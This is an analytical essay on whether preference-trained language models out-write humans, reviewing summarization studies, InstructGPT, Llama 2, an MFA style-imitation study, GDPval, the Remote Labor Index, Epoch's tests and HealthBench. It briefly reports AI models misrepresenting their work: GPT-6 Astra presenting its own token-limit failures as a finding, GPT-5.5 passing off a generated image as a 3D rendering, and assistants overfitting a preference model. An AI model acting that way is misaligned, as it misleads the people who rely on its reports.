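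Using the median reply prevented the researchers from selecting the model's best replies, but it also excluded its worst. A person who asks an assistant a question usually sees one reply, which could be the worst of the 17. The researchers also chose the "typical" reply using a preference model of the kind the assistant had been trained to score well on. That preference model tended to score the models' replies above the writers', and Bai and colleagues suspected that this was largely because the assistants had overfitted to it, learning to match its particular scoring patterns as well as what people like.

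The two win rates are also somewhat inconsistent with how crowdworkers ranked the two models elsewhere. Against the same writers, the helpful and harmless model won 56% of the time and the helpful-only model 51%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this implies that the first would beat the second about 55% of the time. The researchers presumed that the writers' prompts differed from the crowdworkers' usual conversations, and they drew the writers' level on their chart as a wide band instead of a line. If a change of prompts can move the results by several points, it could also erase a lead of one point or even six.

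The comparison therefore supports a modest version of the writing claim, limited to easy requests and typical replies. It doesn't support the judging claim, and the researchers pointed out errors in the model's replies that most readers would miss.

### What InstructGPT compared

InstructGPT is probably the best-known early model that learned to follow general instructions through preference training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports very high win rates for it, but these are easy to misread because none comes from a comparison with text written by a person.

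About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations for roughly 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine outputs, so each prompt yielded many comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings and used it in reinforcement learning to produce InstructGPT. It then tested InstructGPT mainly on prompts submitted by its customers.

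Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 was given a prompt designed to make it follow instructions. They also preferred it to versions of GPT-3 trained on two public collections of language tasks, in 78% and 79% of comparisons. Raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as those who had, so the model hadn't merely learned the quirks of its own raters.

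InstructGPT had a win rate of about 73% against the supervised model, which was trained on demonstrations. This result is the most likely to cause confusion, because readers may mistake it for a win over the demonstrations themselves. A model's outputs can be worse than the demonstrations it learned from, as the large supervised model's were in the 2020 summarization experiment.

If preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, InstructGPT would win the missing comparison with its demonstrators as long as the supervised model wins more than about 27% of its own comparisons with them. The supervised summarizer's 43% was well above that, and WebGPT's figures imply about 37% for its supervised model against the demonstrators, which is also above it. So InstructGPT may well have beaten its demonstrators by a comfortable margin, but this is a guess based on other tasks and other writers.

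The appendices don't include the comparison either, although demonstrations appear there in a few places. When choosing contractors, the researchers scored applicants' sample demonstrations for sensitive prompts on a scale of 1 to 7 and generally looked for an average of at least 6. They did not score a model's answers alongside these demonstrations.

Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues also shifted the reward model's scores so that the demonstrations averaged zero. A positive score for an InstructGPT output therefore means that it scored above the average demonstration. But the score only predicts how human raters would judge the output, and InstructGPT was trained to raise that score, so it can't replace actual human ratings. Bai and colleagues distrusted the same kind of evidence when it favored their own assistant.

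The closest thing to a direct comparison is a set of five prompts, each printed with a contractor's demonstration and the outputs of GPT-3 and InstructGPT. The researchers chose the prompts to show a range of tasks but did not select flattering outputs. They give no ratings, but the human demonstrations seem to compare rather well with the models' outputs.

One prompt asks for a shopping list based on a recipe for stuffed zucchini. The contractor listed the ingredients in one line and dropped the first letter of "zucchini". InstructGPT's list began with an instruction to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes, made up most of the quantities, and included a cup of chopped zucchini pulp, which isn't something people shop for. Another prompt asks for one good and one bad sign in a news report about jobs. The contractor gave two short facts, with a small error in one number. InstructGPT's good sign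 was that recent job gains had been greater than in earlier months, but the report said gains had slowed.

Five examples are too few to establish a win rate, and contractors wrote these prompts themselves. The main test used customers' prompts, which made up only about a ninth of the training prompts that had demonstrations. Still, the examples are a reason not to assume that a model that beats its supervised version also beats the people both learned from.

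### The claim in the Llama 2 paper

By 2023, some researchers wrote as if it were settled that language models could write better than human annotators. In *Llama 2*, a paper about a family of language models from Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote that language models can surpass human annotators in certain tasks. They took this as a sign of superior writing ability, which they credited to preference training.

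They supported the statement by citing two studies of OpenAI's ChatGPT, not with an experiment of their own. *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks* (Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli, 2023) compared ChatGPT with people at labeling texts, for example by topic or by the position a text takes. A model could be excellent at this kind of classification without writing well. *Is ChatGPT better than Human Annotators?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2023) is more relevant because it tested writing, though only very short texts of one unusual kind. People compared explanations of why certain tweets were implicitly hateful, and tended to find ChatGPT's explanations clearer than human-written ones.

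The Llama 2 researchers looked through 180 examples and found that their model's outputs were often competitive with answers their annotators had written by hand. The developers did this check informally on their own model. It also can't show what preference training added, because the model had learned only from demonstrations.

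## How good were the human texts that lost?

People wrote most of the losing texts for purposes other than the test. A Reddit user ends a post with a short summary for others on the forum, and a news editor writes bullet points to go under a headline. A rater then compares these texts with a model's output by a standard the writer never saw. The model may win because it writes well, or because it was trained to meet that standard.

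### Summaries for people who could read the post

Reddit users write summaries for people who can also see the post and its title, while Stiennon and colleagues had in mind a reader who sees only the summary. One man's summary of his post about a beach date could mislead someone who read only it, but he had titled the post "First date ever, going to the beach. Would like some tips", so few people on the forum would have misunderstood him.

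Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, warns in its description of the Reddit dataset that only some users write these lines as true summaries. Others use them to ask a question, ask for help or pass judgment on what happened.

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) includes a typical case. A woman suspected that her boyfriend had visited an old flame early in their relationship. In her own summary, she wrote that she had once asked him whether he went to meet a girl and thought he had lied, and she ended with "Should I ask if he lied?" She left out that the girl was an old flame, that he had denied it when they were both drunk, and that he had lied to her before. The line works well as a question to people who have just read the post, but someone who reads only the summary misses most of the story.

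OpenAI's raters could give some credit for a line like this, because their instructions included serving the same purpose as the post, though only as the fourth of six qualities. The posters still didn't know the criteria they would be judged by, and they had no reason to use the 48 tokens the model was allowed. The researchers could adjust for differences in length, but not for differences in purpose.

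Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), who include some of the same researchers, remark in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* that Reddit posters' summaries "are often not good summaries of the original text".

### How three copied sentences beat the news references

The news articles provide a clearer case, because the summaries that beat the human references required no writing. In the 2020 test by Stiennon and colleagues, copying an article's first three sentences scored an average of 6.23 out of 7, while the human references averaged 5.54.

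Length explains much of the gap. The copied sentences averaged 475 characters and the references 314. The researchers estimated that the copied sentences would have scored 5.68 at the references' length, still slightly higher than the references.

To find out whether the raters had made a mistake, the researchers looked at individual judgments. In 20 of 143 cases, raters had scored the copied sentences at least three points above the reference. There were only 7 cases with large gaps in the other direction. Without the 20 cases, the references would have gained about half a point relative to the copied sentences, so a minority of very bad references caused most of the difference.

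Of those 20 references, 13 left out one of the article's key points and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. Both faults probably come from how the dataset was built. The references are the news sites' own "highlights", which editors often wrote for readers who had already seen the headline, but the dataset doesn't include the headlines. A reference that avoids repeating the headline therefore seems to miss the main point, and a fact that the editor took from outside the article looks made up.

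The researchers had even told raters to put less weight on how smoothly the sentences ran together, because editors wrote the reference highlights as bullet points. The researchers concluded that treating highlights as reference summaries is potentially problematic.

The raters in the 2019 study by Ziegler and colleagues may well have favored copied text as a shortcut, but some of their votes for the first three sentences of news articles were probably deserved.

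A model does not need preference training to beat references this weak. T5, a Google language model that other researchers had trained to imitate the highlights, scored 5.92 in the 2020 test. Its summaries were almost exactly as long as the highlights, so length can't explain its lead. T5 copied heavily from the article: about 69% of its word pairs appeared there in the same order, compared with 37% for the highlights. OpenAI's own supervised news model scored 5.40, so imitation did not always help. But if a model can beat the texts it learned from without any human comparisons, beating those texts is poor evidence of what comparisons add.

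### What happened when researchers paid for better references

*Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2023) measured how much difference the references make. It used the CNN and Daily Mail articles and a second standard dataset, XSUM, whose reference summaries are the bold openings of BBC articles.

The six freelancers hired to write the summaries had experience writing blog posts, product descriptions or introductions for web pages, and had done best in a trial round of five articles. They wrote about 50 words per summary, as if for a newsletter covering the news. Each summary took them about 12 to 15 minutes and paid $4. The model was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions.

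Crowdworkers then rated the summaries for faithfulness (whether the article supports the summary), coherence and relevance. Faithfulness is a yes-or-no judgment, shown here as a percentage, and the other two scores run from 1 to 5.

| Source of summary | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard references | 64% | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 93% | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 98% | 4.26 | 4.40 |

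Nearly all of the model's apparent superiority over people came from the choice of human text. It looks far better than the standard references but about equal to the freelancers' texts, slightly ahead on two qualities and behind on the third.

The BBC references were especially bad, with only 37% rated faithful. The dataset uses each article's bold opening as the summary and removes it from the article, so any fact that the BBC gave only in the opening seems unsupported. Instruct Davinci's faithfulness on BBC articles fell from 97% to 77% when the researchers gave it five of these references as examples.

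Two summaries of a Daily Mail article about a pink Hermès handbag on sale for £140,000 show the difference in quality. The standard reference begins with a "rare tote" too exclusive for shops, calls it a good investment, and ends by naming two celebrities who like Hermès, but it never gives the price or says that Hermès made the bag. The freelancer's summary gives both the brand and the price in its first sentence.

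Zhang and colleagues also ran a direct comparison, which controlled length more carefully than the earlier experiments did. Instruct Davinci tended to exceed any word limit, so they asked it for 25 words to get about 50. Its summaries averaged 52.0 words and the freelancers' 53.2. Six raters, who did not know which summary was which, each judged the same 100 pairs and could call a tie.

Overall, the raters liked the two sources equally, which seems to reflect differences in taste rather than indifference. Individual raters consistently favored either the model or the freelancers, and agreement between raters was only 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed more, at 0.32, about which summary contained more facts, and the freelancers' summaries won that comparison 51.1% of the time.

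Runs of words copied from the article averaged about 12 words in the model's summaries and 2 in the freelancers'. One of the six raters had also written summaries for the study, paraphrasing as freely as the other freelancers, yet preferred the model's 57% of the time. With 100 pairs, that could easily be chance, but people may not write the kind of text they like best.

OpenAI had not published exactly how it trained this version of GPT-3, so the tie can't be credited to preference training. It is much better evidence about the quality of the standard human summaries, because a model can beat those easily and still only match a freelancer who spends 15 minutes on the task.

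### Replacing the Reddit summaries

Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers allow a similar check for Reddit. In the 2022 paper, Scheurer and colleagues reported that InstructGPT won 35% of comparisons with human summaries, while a model trained by their own method won 51%. They described their model's summarization ability as roughly human-level.

The researchers use written criticism instead of choices. A person explains what is wrong with a model's summary, the model produces 20 revisions, and the researchers keep the one most similar in meaning to the criticism. They then train a model to imitate the revisions they kept. The result is impressive because they needed criticism of only 100 summaries.

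However, Reddit users had written the human summaries for their own posts, so "human-level" means as good as the posters' summaries. The comparison has the same mismatch of purpose as OpenAI's experiment. The test was also small, with 100 posts and a standard error of 5 percentage points, and one of the researchers ranked the summaries.

The posters' summaries had some merit. The posters knew their own stories, and InstructGPT, a capable general model not trained specifically for this task, beat them only 35% of the time. Beating them by a wide margin was a real achievement for OpenAI's much smaller summarization models, though not the same as beating a good writer.

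Scheurer and colleagues commissioned the new summaries for their 2023 paper, and evaluators preferred them to the posters' own 72% of the time. The 31 annotators who wrote them had passed a trial. The researchers gave them detailed instructions and asked for an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens. The annotators spent an average of 195 seconds on each summary. Their summaries averaged 41 tokens, compared with 32.5 for the posters', so some of their advantage probably came from length.

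With these figures, the Bradley–Terry model can use a summarizer's win rate against the posters' summaries to predict its win rate against the annotators' summaries. The table compares these predictions with the win rates that the researchers measured in 2023.

| Model | Against posters, 2022 | Against annotators, predicted | Against annotators, measured in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 35% | 17% | 22.5% |
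| Model trained on written criticism | 51% | 29% | 31.3% |

The predictions are fairly close, although both the raters and the training had changed. The 2023 model learned from criticism of 5,000 summaries, 50 times as many as in 2022, and the researchers chose revisions differently. Even so, a method that had seemed to match people now lost more than two-thirds of its comparisons.

By the same calculation, OpenAI's larger 2020 model, which had a 70% win rate, would win about 48% of the time against the annotators. This estimate is rough because OpenAI's raters never saw the annotators' summaries and might have liked them less. But it suggests that a person with the right instructions could have matched the model with three minutes of work.

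Preference training did help in the 2023 experiment. The annotators had also compared pairs of model summaries, and Scheurer and colleagues trained a reward model on those choices. When it picked the best of 64 summaries from the model trained on criticism, the win rate against the annotators rose to 50.8%, with a standard error of 1.9 points. The annotators' judgments had helped a model write about as well as they did, but not better. This experiment tests the writing claim much more directly than OpenAI's Reddit experiment, because the same person made the comparison, wrote the criticism and wrote the ideal summary for each post.

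Commissioned references were clearly better than model outputs on the much harder task of summarizing whole books. Wu and colleagues trained models on demonstrations and comparisons to summarize short sections first and then summarize the summaries. The main test used 40 popular books published in 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, then rated the models' summaries and each other's. More than 15% of the best large model's summaries scored 5 out of 7 and more than 5% scored 6, but on average the models did significantly worse than the readers. The better references don't fully explain this gap, because the models often produced a list of events without a coherent story.

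### What a fair reference needs

The writer needs the same instructions as the model and the raters. This is probably the most important condition, because neither skill nor time makes up for doing a different task. News editors presumably write better than most Reddit users, but their highlights still lost to three copied sentences. The news highlights and the posters' summaries in the 2019, 2020 and 2022 experiments don't meet this condition. WebGPT's demonstrators, the 2023 annotators and the people who read the books come close to meeting it. Anthropic's freelancers meet it only in part, because they worked from a few examples.

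The writer also needs enough time. WebGPT's demonstrators had about 15 minutes for an answer, and Zhang and colleagues allowed nearly as long for 50 words. Nobody knows how long the Reddit posters took, but the 2023 annotators had three minutes. That may be enough for a sentence or two about a Reddit post, though a careful writer could probably use more.

The writers' skill is harder to judge from the papers. Anthropic and Zhang and colleagues both hired people for their writing ability, and Zhang and colleagues tested them first. WebGPT's demonstrators were mostly graduates, but a degree doesn't show that someone writes well. None of these experiments used established authors or experts in the subject.

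The human and model texts should be about the same length, unless length is part of what the test is meant to measure. Zhang and colleagues matched the lengths in advance. Stiennon and colleagues restricted the range of lengths and adjusted the results afterward, while Wu and colleagues told raters to judge each summary in light of its length. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues made their model write between 55 and 75 tokens regardless of how long the human summary was.

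Finally, raters should not know which text came from the model. Ziegler and colleagues hid the labels and shuffled the order, which helps, but style can still reveal the source, as it could when raters compared WebGPT's answers with Reddit's. An attentive rater might also have noticed how much Instruct Davinci copied. WebGPT's test against its demonstrators was better blinded than most because the styles were similar.

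No early experiment clearly meets all five conditions. OpenAI's 2020 Reddit test had carefully trained raters and a reasonable adjustment for length, but its human texts don't meet the condition on instructions, and the posters' time and skill are unknown. WebGPT's test against its demonstrators does well on instructions, time and blinding, and the model won 56% of the time. The model only tied with the freelancers' news summaries, which come closest to meeting all five conditions.

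## Do models still win against skilled professionals when experts judge?

The model that tied with the news freelancers was a version of GPT-3. Since 2025, researchers have asked experts to judge the work of much stronger models against that of professionals and trainees. The models have done well at short literary passages and clearly specified office work, but they still fail most freelance projects.

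These tests measure what models can do, but they don't isolate the effect of training on human comparisons, because companies now train their models in many other ways too. In *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a 2026 model, OpenAI credits its work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. Reinforcement learning doesn't always need human raters, since a program can check the answer to a calculation or test whether code runs.

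### Imitating famous authors

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, recruited 28 writers from top American creative writing programs. Nearly all had or were working toward a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the highest American degree for creative writers. They had to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang, Salman Rushdie or Margaret Atwood.

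Each writer received 20 excerpts from the author's books, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. Writers earned $75 per passage and had no time limit. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all old models by the standards of late 2026, received the same instructions.

The researchers paired each of the 150 human passages with a model's passage in the style of the same author. Three of the MFA writers and 19 college-educated readers recruited online judged each pair. No writer judged a pair that included their own passage. The judges weren't told which passage came from a model. To compare writing quality, they saw only the two passages and chose the one that was better written overall. To compare style, they also saw the original passage by the imitated author and chose the better imitation.

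This is a much harder test for a model than Reddit summaries. The human writers were skilled, had the same instructions as the models, had as much time as they wanted, and knew that readers would compare their passages with others. The main weakness is that readers may have recognized the models' style.

Chakrabarty and colleagues report their results as odds ratios, which are easy to misread. For writing quality, the MFA readers' odds ratio was 0.13, which the researchers describe as roughly an eightfold preference for human writing. But their statistical model compares the odds that readers choose the AI passage with the odds that they choose the human one. If readers choose the AI passage with probability $p$, this gives:

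$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The odds ratio therefore counts the preference twice. An odds ratio of 0.13 means that MFA readers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, so they chose the human one almost three times as often, not eight times. The formula also reproduces the probabilities the researchers published for the second part of their study, in which they gave a model extra training. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage. The first column of percentages applies the formula to the published odds ratios, and the second gives the researchers' own figures.

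| Readers and question | Instructions only | After training on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| MFA readers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| MFA readers, style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |

When the models had only the instructions, general readers judged the models' passages better written by a modest but statistically significant margin (an odds ratio of 1.82), while the MFA readers strongly preferred the writing of their fellow writers.

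### Why the readers disagreed

The general readers also agreed little with one another about writing quality, scoring 0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.41 for the MFA readers. Their 57% is therefore best understood as a slight average preference among people with very different tastes, and measuring it reliably took thousands of judgments.

In a later paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) give more detail about the readers' reasons. The lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organization and clarity, and often said that a passage was "easier to follow". The experts wrote about narrative voice, the inner lives of characters, imagery and sentence structure, and how these served the meaning of the passage. A smooth but conventional passage could therefore please the lay judges and bore the experts.

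The MFA readers may also have recognized the models' writing. Pangram, a program for detecting AI text, flagged 97% of the models' passages and none of the human ones. MFA readers were less likely to choose a passage the higher Pangram scored its likelihood of being AI-written, while the score seemed to make little difference to general readers. The experts may have disliked the clichés and other habits that give a model away, or they may have guessed which passage was AI-written and marked it down for that reason. Chakrabarty and colleagues measured three features typical of AI writing, including the density of clichés, and found that together they accounted for about a quarter of the link between detection and preference, so both explanations remain possible.

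These results matter for preference training because a company's choice of raters helps determine what its model learns. Training on the general readers' choices would have done little to remove the habits that put off the MFA readers. A claim that people prefer a model's writing therefore means little without a description of the raters. The higher agreement among experts doesn't settle which group was right, since people who have studied in similar programs may share tastes as well as skills.

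### After training on the authors' books

For the second part of the study, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, and divided the books into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate version of GPT-4o for each author to produce the original passage from its description. They left out the passages that the human writers had been asked to imitate.

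This training reversed the experts' preference. MFA readers now chose the model's passage 58% of the time for quality and 74% for style, and general readers preferred it by a wider margin. Pangram flagged only 3% of the new passages as AI-generated, which makes it much harder to argue that readers could tell which passages were the model's. The extra training used only imitation, with no comparisons between outputs, so the result is relevant to whether good enough demonstrations could replace comparisons.

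The experts' preference for the AI passages is less certain on quality than on style. The 95% confidence interval for the quality odds ratio runs from 1.16 to 3.02, which corresponds to choosing the AI passage between about 52% and 63% of the time. The researchers generated only one passage for each of the 30 authors and compared it with three human passages, so the 90 pairs contain only 30 different AI passages.

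Results for individual authors look stronger, but they combine the two groups of readers, and 21 of the 24 people who judged each pair were general readers. The model won most of the quality judgments for 28 of the 30 authors, with a median win rate of 67%. These figures give little evidence of what experts thought of each imitation.

The trained models also had an advantage in preparation. The human writers saw 20 excerpts from an author, though they may have read more on their own, while the model trained on everything the author had published. The result is no less impressive as a measure of what a model can do, but it no longer compares human writers and a model working from the same material.

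Chakrabarty and Dhillon's 2026 paper reports that experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when models had only instructions, and AI writing in 62% after the extra training. These figures look more decisive than those in the table, but they probably come from the same judgments, counted differently, so the second paper shouldn't count as a replication. Both papers describe 28 MFA writers, three language models and 50 authors. Three experts judged each pair, and 82.7% is 124 of 150 pairs, while 62% is 56 of 90. The later figures therefore probably show how often a majority of the three experts favored one side, which exaggerates a lean in individual votes.

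The study also includes interviews with 21 of the writers, who learned that they had preferred passages by a model. Many said they could no longer confidently tell good AI writing from human writing, and some questioned their own expertise. These reactions make it less likely that the writers had knowingly favored the model, but they don't show whether the writers' choices were right.

At most, the study shows that a model trained on an author's books can write a short imitation that trained writers like at least as much as their peers' attempts. It doesn't show that a model can write a novel as good as the author's, or invent a style worth imitating. Chakrabarty and colleagues chose short passages partly because the models of the time could not sustain a plot and consistent themes over thousands of words.

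### Office work judged by other professionals

Most paid writing is less literary than this and goes into reports, spreadsheets, slides and other documents that people need for their jobs. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI built a test, *GDPval*, from this kind of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the American economy. The researchers published 220 of the tasks.

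Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience created the tasks from their own work. They had to pass an interview, a background check, training and a quiz. Each task consists of a request, often with files to consult, and a professional's finished work. A task would take an expert about seven hours on average. Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and the creators revised it in response.

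These human texts are a stronger baseline than most of those in the early experiments, because the professional had done the same task as the model. The professional may even have had an advantage, having written the request from their own work and so knowing exactly what it meant.

For the 220 published tasks, experts in the relevant occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled pieces of work. A comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. Graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, close to the rates among raters of Reddit summaries and WebGPT's answers. These graders had more expertise and spent much more time, but their judgments were not noticeably more consistent, perhaps because the work was also harder to judge.

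The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. That figure counts each tie as a full win for the model, whereas WebGPT's test counted a tie as half a win. Graders preferred the professional's work in the other 52.4%, so the model was still behind.

Graders gave fairly basic reasons for many of the losses. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they didn't follow instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but didn't deliver it. GPT-5 followed instructions better but lost mainly over formatting, including black squares that appeared in more than half of its PDF files. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to carefully check its work as images, the squares disappeared and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

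Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly strong on appearance, such as slide layout and document formatting, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. This pattern is a reason to check separately whether the work that expert judges preferred was also more accurate. The judges may still have been right to value presentation, since a badly formatted document can be useless to a client.

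The blinding was also imperfect. The researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the style or content. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

Scores have since risen quickly. In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of GDPval comparisons, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. The professional won the other 15.1% of GPT-5.5's comparisons, so the model won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

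OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to an October 2026 article on the news site EconoTimes. The best models could therefore probably now score higher on the test than GPT-5.5 did.

GDPval leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. The request contains all the context a worker needs, and there is no client to question or colleague to persuade. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. A high score therefore means a model can often match a professional once somebody has worked out exactly what to ask for.

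### Freelance projects

GPT-5.5 did far worse on another test of paid work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) from freelance professionals' real projects in fields including architecture, product design, animation, audio and data analysis. GPT-5.5 completed 6.3% of the projects to the standard of the freelancer's own work.

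Scale AI's results page, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, describes a test of models on freelance work. The researchers collected 550 projects from freelancers on Upwork and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and professional in quality. The median project took its freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The model receives the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. They decide by majority whether the model's version meets the brief at least as well, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

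Scale AI reports that the evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, compared with 71% in GDPval. But agreement is easy when almost every project fails. If two evaluators each accepted a random 2.5% of projects, the best agent's success rate at launch, they would agree about 95% of the time. The 94.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that evaluators can reliably identify the rare successes.

The best success rate has risen about sixfold since the launch. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8% of projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models have come out since, so the current figure could well be higher. The setup was generous, giving each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs, and a second copy of itself to critique its work and request revisions.

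| Test | What counts as success | GPT-5.5's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | An expert finds the work as good as the professional's, or better | 84.9% |
| Remote Labor Index | Most evaluators find the work at least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | 6.3% |

The two tests define success similarly, so something else must explain the gap. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on projects that had taken freelancers longer, so project length doesn't seem to explain it. The kind of work probably matters more. Many of the freelance projects require operating design or editing software and judging the result by eye or ear, which models still do badly. When the test began, the few successes included audio tasks, simple images, data retrieval and report writing. Models may therefore be much closer to professionals at writing than at the rest of a freelancer's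 work.

In one project, a client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture, but had made it with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to discover the problem, and someone who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work.

The Center for AI Safety found that a model acting as judge had trouble with this kind of inspection. The center adjusted its automated judge until it accepted about as many projects by earlier models as human evaluators did. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times the human rate, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rate. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order.

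A cheaper automated judge could be consistently biased toward newer models even if it agrees with experts nearly as often as other experts do. Patwardhan and colleagues built an automated grader for GDPval that agreed with human experts 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with one another. A judge's errors may also change as models become better at producing work that looks finished.

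### Beating a person and meeting a standard

A model's output can be rated above a human's and still be work an employer would reject, if the human's has worse faults. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, avoided this problem by testing whether models could meet the standard it expects of its own staff. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave leading models tasks from the group's regular work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and scored the results against a list of requirements.

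In October 2026, the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues consider this a failure because they would have rejected or sent back all of the work if an employee had submitted it. They also warn that the models may have met the easier requirements and missed the harder ones.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other language models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A reader who saw only the write-up could easily have been convinced.

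In graphic design, Fable 5.1 produced a crowded chart despite having many examples of Epoch's style, while the group's designer made a clean, simple one. Models generally did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks that required judgment or picking up a pattern from examples. The researchers dropped one basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that task.

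The overall result was the same for the next generation of models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on Epoch's tasks, and none met the employee standard. These are among the strongest models available to the public in late 2026. The result comes from one small organization whose tasks may not represent office work in general, but it is a useful check on GDPval because Epoch's tasks require models to gather context themselves, whereas GDPval mostly provides it.

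### Could doctors improve on a model's answers?

In medicine, experts can test the writing claim by trying to improve the model's answer instead of competing with it. For OpenAI's HealthBench (2025), 262 physicians wrote scoring criteria for 5,000 health conversations. A language model then checked each answer against the criteria for its conversation.

Physicians who wrote their own answers without help from AI scored well below the best models. Other physicians started with models' answers and tried to write better ones. On average, they improved on answers from models available in September 2024 but not on those from models available in April 2025.

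The scoring probably favored the models somewhat. An answer can earn points for each item it covers, which rewards thoroughness. Most doctors also have little practice writing long chat replies to strangers, and they might do much better in an examination room, where they can ask questions and see the patient. A high score also doesn't show that patients who followed the advice would be healthier.

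Even so, the doctors' failure to improve on the newer answers is harder to dismiss than if they had written worse answers from scratch, because they started with a good draft and only had to find something to correct or add. Physicians had written the scoring criteria, so the answers were good in ways that physicians could describe. The result supports the claim that models can write better answers than experts, but not that the answers have merits experts couldn't recognize.

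## Would better demonstrations have done as well as comparisons?

Models trained on comparisons usually beat models trained only on demonstrations, but the two kinds of data have rarely been of equal quality. In the 2020 Reddit experiment, the demonstrations were summaries that posters had written for their own purposes, while the comparisons came from raters whom OpenAI had selected, trained and monitored. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better human work rather than from the use of comparisons.

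Stiennon and colleagues acknowledge that a fair test would have spent a similar amount of rater time on high-quality demonstrations and trained a supervised model on those. They had already spent thousands of hours on comparisons and considered the test prohibitively expensive, so they left it to others.

Later data allow a guess at the answer. Annotators hired by Scheurer and colleagues in 2023 took about three and a quarter minutes per summary. At that rate, annotators could have written about 18,000 good demonstrations in a thousand hours. A model that imitated them perfectly would match their 72% win rate against the posters' summaries, slightly better than the 70% of OpenAI's larger preference-trained model.

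Imitation is usually imperfect, and the large supervised model of 2020 won only 43% of its comparisons with the posters it had learned from. If a model trained to imitate the annotators fell equally far short of them, it would beat the posters about 66% of the time under the Bradley–Terry model. This estimate is rough, since the raters differed and 18,000 demonstrations are far fewer than the roughly 117,000 used to train OpenAI's supervised model. But 66% is close enough to the preference-trained model's 70% that the Reddit experiment alone can't show that comparisons were necessary.

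### The same hours spent both ways

Wu and colleagues ran the missing test a year later, in their work on summarizing books. The same trained raters wrote the demonstrations and made the comparisons, which removes the difference in quality. To save time, the researchers ran the test only on short passages from the beginnings of books, with models of 6 billion parameters.

They trained one supervised model on all of their roughly 20,000 demonstrations, another on half of them and a third on a quarter. For each of the two smaller sets, they collected about as many comparisons as the set had demonstrations, fitted a reward model, and ran one round of reinforcement learning. The hours in the table are based on the average time per label, which was 6.5 minutes for a demonstration and 1.8 for a comparison.

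| Human labels | Rater time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | about 1,080 hours | Baseline |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | about 690 hours | About as good as 10,000 demonstrations |
| 20,000 demonstrations | about 2,170 hours | Baseline |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | about 1,380 hours | Significantly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

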